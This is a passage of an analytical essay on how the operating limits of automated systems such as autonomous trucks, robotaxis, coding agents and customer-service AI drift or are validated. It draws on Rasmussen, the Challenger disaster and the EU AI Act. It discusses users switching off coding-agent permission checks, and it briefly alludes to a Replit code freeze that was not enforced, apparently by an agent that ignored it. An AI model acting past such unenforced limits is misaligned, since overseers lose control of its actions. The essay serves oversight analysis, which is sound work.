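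A defender of software agents can argue that they have an advantage over trucks because a company can log every action, replay old cases with a new model and reverse many mistakes, while nobody can undo a crash. Khlaaf notes that software fails because of flaws in its design, not because parts wear out at random. Fixing the cause of one logged failure can therefore protect every copy of the agent.

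This reply is convincing for work that people can check and undo, but much less convincing for payments, emails and medicines. Logs also help only if someone reads them in time.

People may also come to rely on being able to undo changes. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, argues that when designers add a safety margin, workers tend to adapt and use it up. Safety then depends on how well the system recovers from mistakes. A developer who knows that every edit can be undone may reasonably stop reading each one, but may then miss a command that can't be undone.

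### Why boundaries move

Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, developed a model that explains how a boundary can weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it. He pictures work as a space with limits on several sides. The company fails if costs are too high, people can't cope if the workload is too heavy, and an accident happens if the work becomes too careless.

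Within these limits, people have some freedom in how they do a job, and they try small variations. Managers favour the cheaper ones, and workers favour those that take less effort. Each change may be sensible, but together they move the work away from the limits on cost and workload and towards the safety limit.

People can usually tell when they are over budget or overworked. The limit of safety is harder to see, especially when a system has several layers of protection. If one layer stops working, the others still prevent most accidents, so nothing obvious happens.

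For example, suppose an agent attempts a dangerous action once every ten days, and two independent checks each miss 10% of these attempts. Both checks miss the same action about once in 1,000 days. If the company removes one check to save money, a dangerous action gets through about once in 100 days. But there is still a 74% chance that none gets through in the first month. Managers would see lower costs and a clean record, and might conclude that the check had been unnecessary.

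Rasmussen argues that disasters such as the Bhopal chemical leak and the Chernobyl explosion came from this kind of drift rather than a coincidence of independent mistakes. For the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, he describes how people in different parts of the organisation made decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking. They were trying to do their own jobs efficiently and couldn't see how their decisions combined.

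Several of the six cases fit this pattern. The cost pressure is clear at Aurora, which needs to run its trucks in more places and in worse weather to reach its revenue target. The pull towards less effort is clearest among users of coding agents, who approve 97% of permission prompts and often turn the prompts off. Before the crash in Tempe, Uber had removed several layers of protection from its test cars and kept running them.

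However, Rasmussen's evidence comes mainly from accidents. Companies that drifted for a while and then corrected themselves don't appear in court reports, so the model can't show how often drift ends in disaster. Some companies in these cases also resisted these pressures. Waymo apparently kept cars off the road in bad weather although Uber complained, and Klarna made it easier to reach human staff.

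Rasmussen recommends making the limit of safety explicit and visible, and letting people practise working near it. Safety campaigns can also counter drift, but only while they continue. He suggests that working close to a known limit may be safer than requiring a very large margin, because people under pressure will erode the margin in unpredictable ways. His advice supports publishing a maximum wind speed or rainfall instead of a phrase such as "heavy wind", and testing how well users recognise dangerous commands, as Anthropic did, and telling them the results.

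The sociologist Diane Vaughan explains why experts may miss the drift even when they look for it. She studied the Challenger disaster, in which the space shuttle broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that engineers had advised against launching below 53°F because cold could stop the rubber seals in the booster rockets from working. The temperature at launch was 36°F.

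Vaughan found that NASA had followed its decision procedure consistently, though she had expected to find managers who had knowingly broken the rules. Engineers knew the seals had problems on earlier flights. After each flight they worked out what had gone wrong and made a repair. The shuttle kept returning, so NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance". In her book, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she writes that engineers and managers developed a view that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong".

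The successful flights were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Challenger's last launch was the shuttle programme's 25th, and 24 flights without a disaster rule out only failure rates above about 12%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Flights in warmer weather were also little evidence of how safe a launch at 36°F would be.

In the terms used for AI agents, the cold took the launch outside its operating domain, and the engineers noticed. That didn't stop the launch, because NASA's managers wanted proof that it would be unsafe, and the engineers had too little data to provide it. If the rule had been to extend the domain only with evidence that doing so was safe, the lack of data about cold launches would have kept the shuttle on the ground.

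Vaughan's account is a useful warning about repeated repairs, such as Waymo's corrections for school buses and freeway construction zones. Those corrections don't show that Waymo has normalised either problem, and its overall crash record is far better evidence of safety than 24 shuttle flights. But a lack of injuries would be weak evidence that the latest repair worked.

### Which changes were validated

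In the table, a change counts as a validated extension if there is public evidence that the company examined the new hazards, or the loss of a protection, beforehand. It counts as boundary erosion if there is good reason to think such evidence was missing. If outsiders can't tell, the change is undecided.

The result of the change doesn't matter for this purpose, because an accident can follow even a careful extension, and a careless extension can go well for years.

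| Change | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora's launch between Dallas and Houston | Validated extension | It completed a safety case first and published its methods. |
| Aurora's extension to El Paso | Validated extension | It identified dust storms as a hazard and tested its sensors in dust. |
| Waymo's expansion to new cities | Validated extension | It tests in stages and publishes crash results from existing cities. |
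| Auto mode as the default in Claude Code | Validated extension for users who approve nearly everything | Anthropic compared the classifier with human reviewers and published how often it failed. |
| Uber's removal of the second operator | Boundary erosion | Its reasons covered note-taking but not the lost protection. |
| Klarna's expansion of its AI assistant | Probably boundary erosion, later partly reversed | Its chief executive admitted giving cost too much weight and said quality had suffered. |
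| Users switching off a coding agent's permission checks | Boundary erosion, unless the agent runs in a sandbox | Few users are likely to test the agent first. |
| Aurora's night, weather, Laredo and customer-site extensions | Undecided | It reported that it had validated them but published few results. |
| Waymo's return to freeways | Undecided | It made corrections, but outsiders can't see the tests, and the problem came back. |
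| Auto mode in Anthropic's other apps | Undecided | The published figures cover only Claude Code. |
| Doctronic's planned move to fewer medical reviews | Undecided | It depends on results from the first phase that aren't yet public. |

Waymo's expansion is the most debatable of the validated extensions, because results from Phoenix don't prove that a car can handle another city's weather and roads. But the published mileage is large enough, and covers enough cities, to make the staged tests credible. The freeway extension is closer to erosion than the other undecided changes are, because the earlier tests evidently didn't predict what would happen.

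Tesla's Autopilot doesn't fit in the table because Tesla never confined the system to the roads it was designed for, so there was no enforced boundary to erode. The code freeze at Replit wasn't enforced either, since it existed only in a conversation. An audit that checks only for changes to a boundary would miss both problems.

The table also reflects which companies have been investigated. Federal investigators obtained Uber's internal records because a crash had killed a woman. Without the crash, outsiders would probably know only that Uber had changed its staffing, and the table would list that change as undecided. Some of the other undecided changes may be erosion that nobody has had reason to investigate, and some may be careful extensions by companies that don't publish their tests.

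### What holds a boundary in place

Limits enforced in code are the only protection that works during the task. A payment tool with a $100 refund limit will reject larger refunds even when nobody is supervising the agent. But code can enforce only what it can check, and whoever controls the code can change the limits. Aurora can add a route to its software, and a user can turn off a coding agent's checks in seconds, so someone also has to control changes to the code.

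An outside party with a veto can hold a company back, but the veto is weaker if the company can easily take its business elsewhere. Paccar held Aurora back until Aurora bought trucks from another manufacturer. Rasmussen describes a similar weakness in shipping during the 1980s. When business was poor, competition weakened the insurers and national authorities that should have restrained shipowners, and the owners influenced the organisations that certified their ships.

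A permit has this advantage when the regulator controls the only market the company wants to enter. Waymo can't avoid California's freeway ban for passengers in the state by choosing a different regulator, and it now bears the burden of proof that fell on the Challenger engineers. But a regulator needs enough expertise to judge the proof, and it may also want the industry to succeed. Utah's AI office has to supervise Doctronic's pilot while also helping companies test new products.

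Regulators are slow as well. Rasmussen cites a finding that American agencies typically needed six to ten years to write detailed safety rules, longer than coding agents based on language models have been in wide use. He describes a shift towards rules that state the required result and let companies decide how to achieve it. The UN's rules for automated driving take this approach, but it works only if somebody checks the result.

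Liability applies after harm occurs, and it can cover dangers that nobody wrote into a permit. It gives a trucking company a strong reason to be careful, because one fatal crash can lead to a very large claim. It works less well for small losses like the one in the Air Canada case, because few customers will bring a claim. It also fails when the victim doesn't know an AI caused the harm, or when the terms of service cap what the company has to pay.

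Published evidence makes the other protections work better, although it doesn't stop anything by itself. A truck maker can use it to decide whether to object, a regulator can compare companies, and a court can see what a company knew. Companies have some legitimate secrets, such as details that would help an attacker, but an error rate is rarely one of them.

If a machine can measure a limit, enforcing it in code and requiring an outsider to approve any change would make it hard to erode by accident. If the limit depends on what a message means, code can restrict the agent's actions but can't reliably keep it within its domain, so the deployment has to rely more on liability and published error rates. Each protection is still necessary when there are several, because each party may relax if it assumes that another is enforcing the limit. Rasmussen expects layers of protection to decay in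 this way.

### What the EU AI Act would require

The European Union's AI Act includes a version of the operating domain and a legal test for some changes to it. These rules will apply to "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including employment, education and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

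The EU postponed both dates in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lists late technical standards among the reasons compliance was harder than expected. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, covering how a company manages quality, had appeared by then.

The law's counterpart to the operating domain is the "intended purpose". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as the use the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use", as described in the provider's instructions, technical documents and sales material. A company that tests an agent for simple refunds but advertises it for every kind of complaint has therefore stated a wider purpose than it tested.

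Unlike a truck's domain, an intended purpose doesn't have to be enforceable by software, and people may use a system for something else. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that under the Commission's draft guidance, foreseeable misuse doesn't by itself become part of the purpose. The provider still has to design human oversight with such misuse in mind.

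A change to a high-risk system after its release is a "substantial modification" if the provider's original assessment didn't foresee or plan it, and if it either affects compliance with the rules or alters the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 43* page states that the system must then undergo a new assessment, so the law in effect requires a validated extension.

Schnurr illustrates the test with a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to choose employees for promotion, gives it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings. Together, these changes would probably be a substantial modification. But the retailer might use the original software for all its vacancies or lower the score needed for the shortlist, or the vendor might replace the underlying model. Any of these could change who gets a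 job, and it isn't clear which would require a new assessment.

Changes the provider planned for in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so a broader assessment exempts more changes. The rule could work like the FDA's change control plans if the provider has to specify tests for each planned change. If a vague description is enough, a provider could cover almost any extension in advance.

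The law also places the provider's duties on a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one by changing its purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 25* page. The original provider must normally help with documents and technical access, but not if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. The maker of a general agent therefore has a reason to include such a statement and leave its customers to produce the evidence.

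The rules on human oversight require more than keeping a person in the loop. The European Commission's *Article 14* page says that the people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it "in a safe state". A safe state resembles a minimal risk condition, but the article doesn't define it, so an agent's provider has to work out what it would be halfway through a transaction. For some uses of remote biometric identification, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

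Adding a person doesn't exempt a system from the high-risk rules, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the draft guidance. Otherwise, a company could avoid the rules by hiring someone to click "approve".

The Act also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. This is a weaker protection, because people who know they may trust a computer too much can still lose concentration after 50 prompts. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. The company using the system decides how many cases a person reviews in an hour, and that workload may matter more than a warning in the manual.

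The Act would directly affect only some systems like those in the six cases. Cars and trucks mostly come under separate vehicle rules. A prescription system could be high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. An ordinary refund or coding agent probably wouldn't be high-risk, even if it could delete a company's database, because the categories depend mainly on what a system is used for, not on what it can access.

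General agents are the hardest to fit into this scheme, because they have no original assessment to compare a change with and their purpose may depend on what they do once they are running. In Schnurr's example, an agent with access to a whole organisation's systems might start contributing to a high-risk task such as recruitment, although nobody deployed it for that. Schnurr thinks the rule on changed purposes suits this situation badly and asks for more guidance. He also warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users of general AI into providers of high-risk systems. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which his paper appeared, and they would benefit from a higher threshold. The concern is still reasonable, because an office worker who asks an assistant to summarise one CV shouldn't need a conformity assessment.

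A company can deal with the recruitment example without waiting for the guidance, by blocking the agent's access to applicants' files until it has decided whether to use the agent for hiring and has tested it for that purpose. The permission system would then enforce a boundary that the agent might not recognise from the wording of a request.
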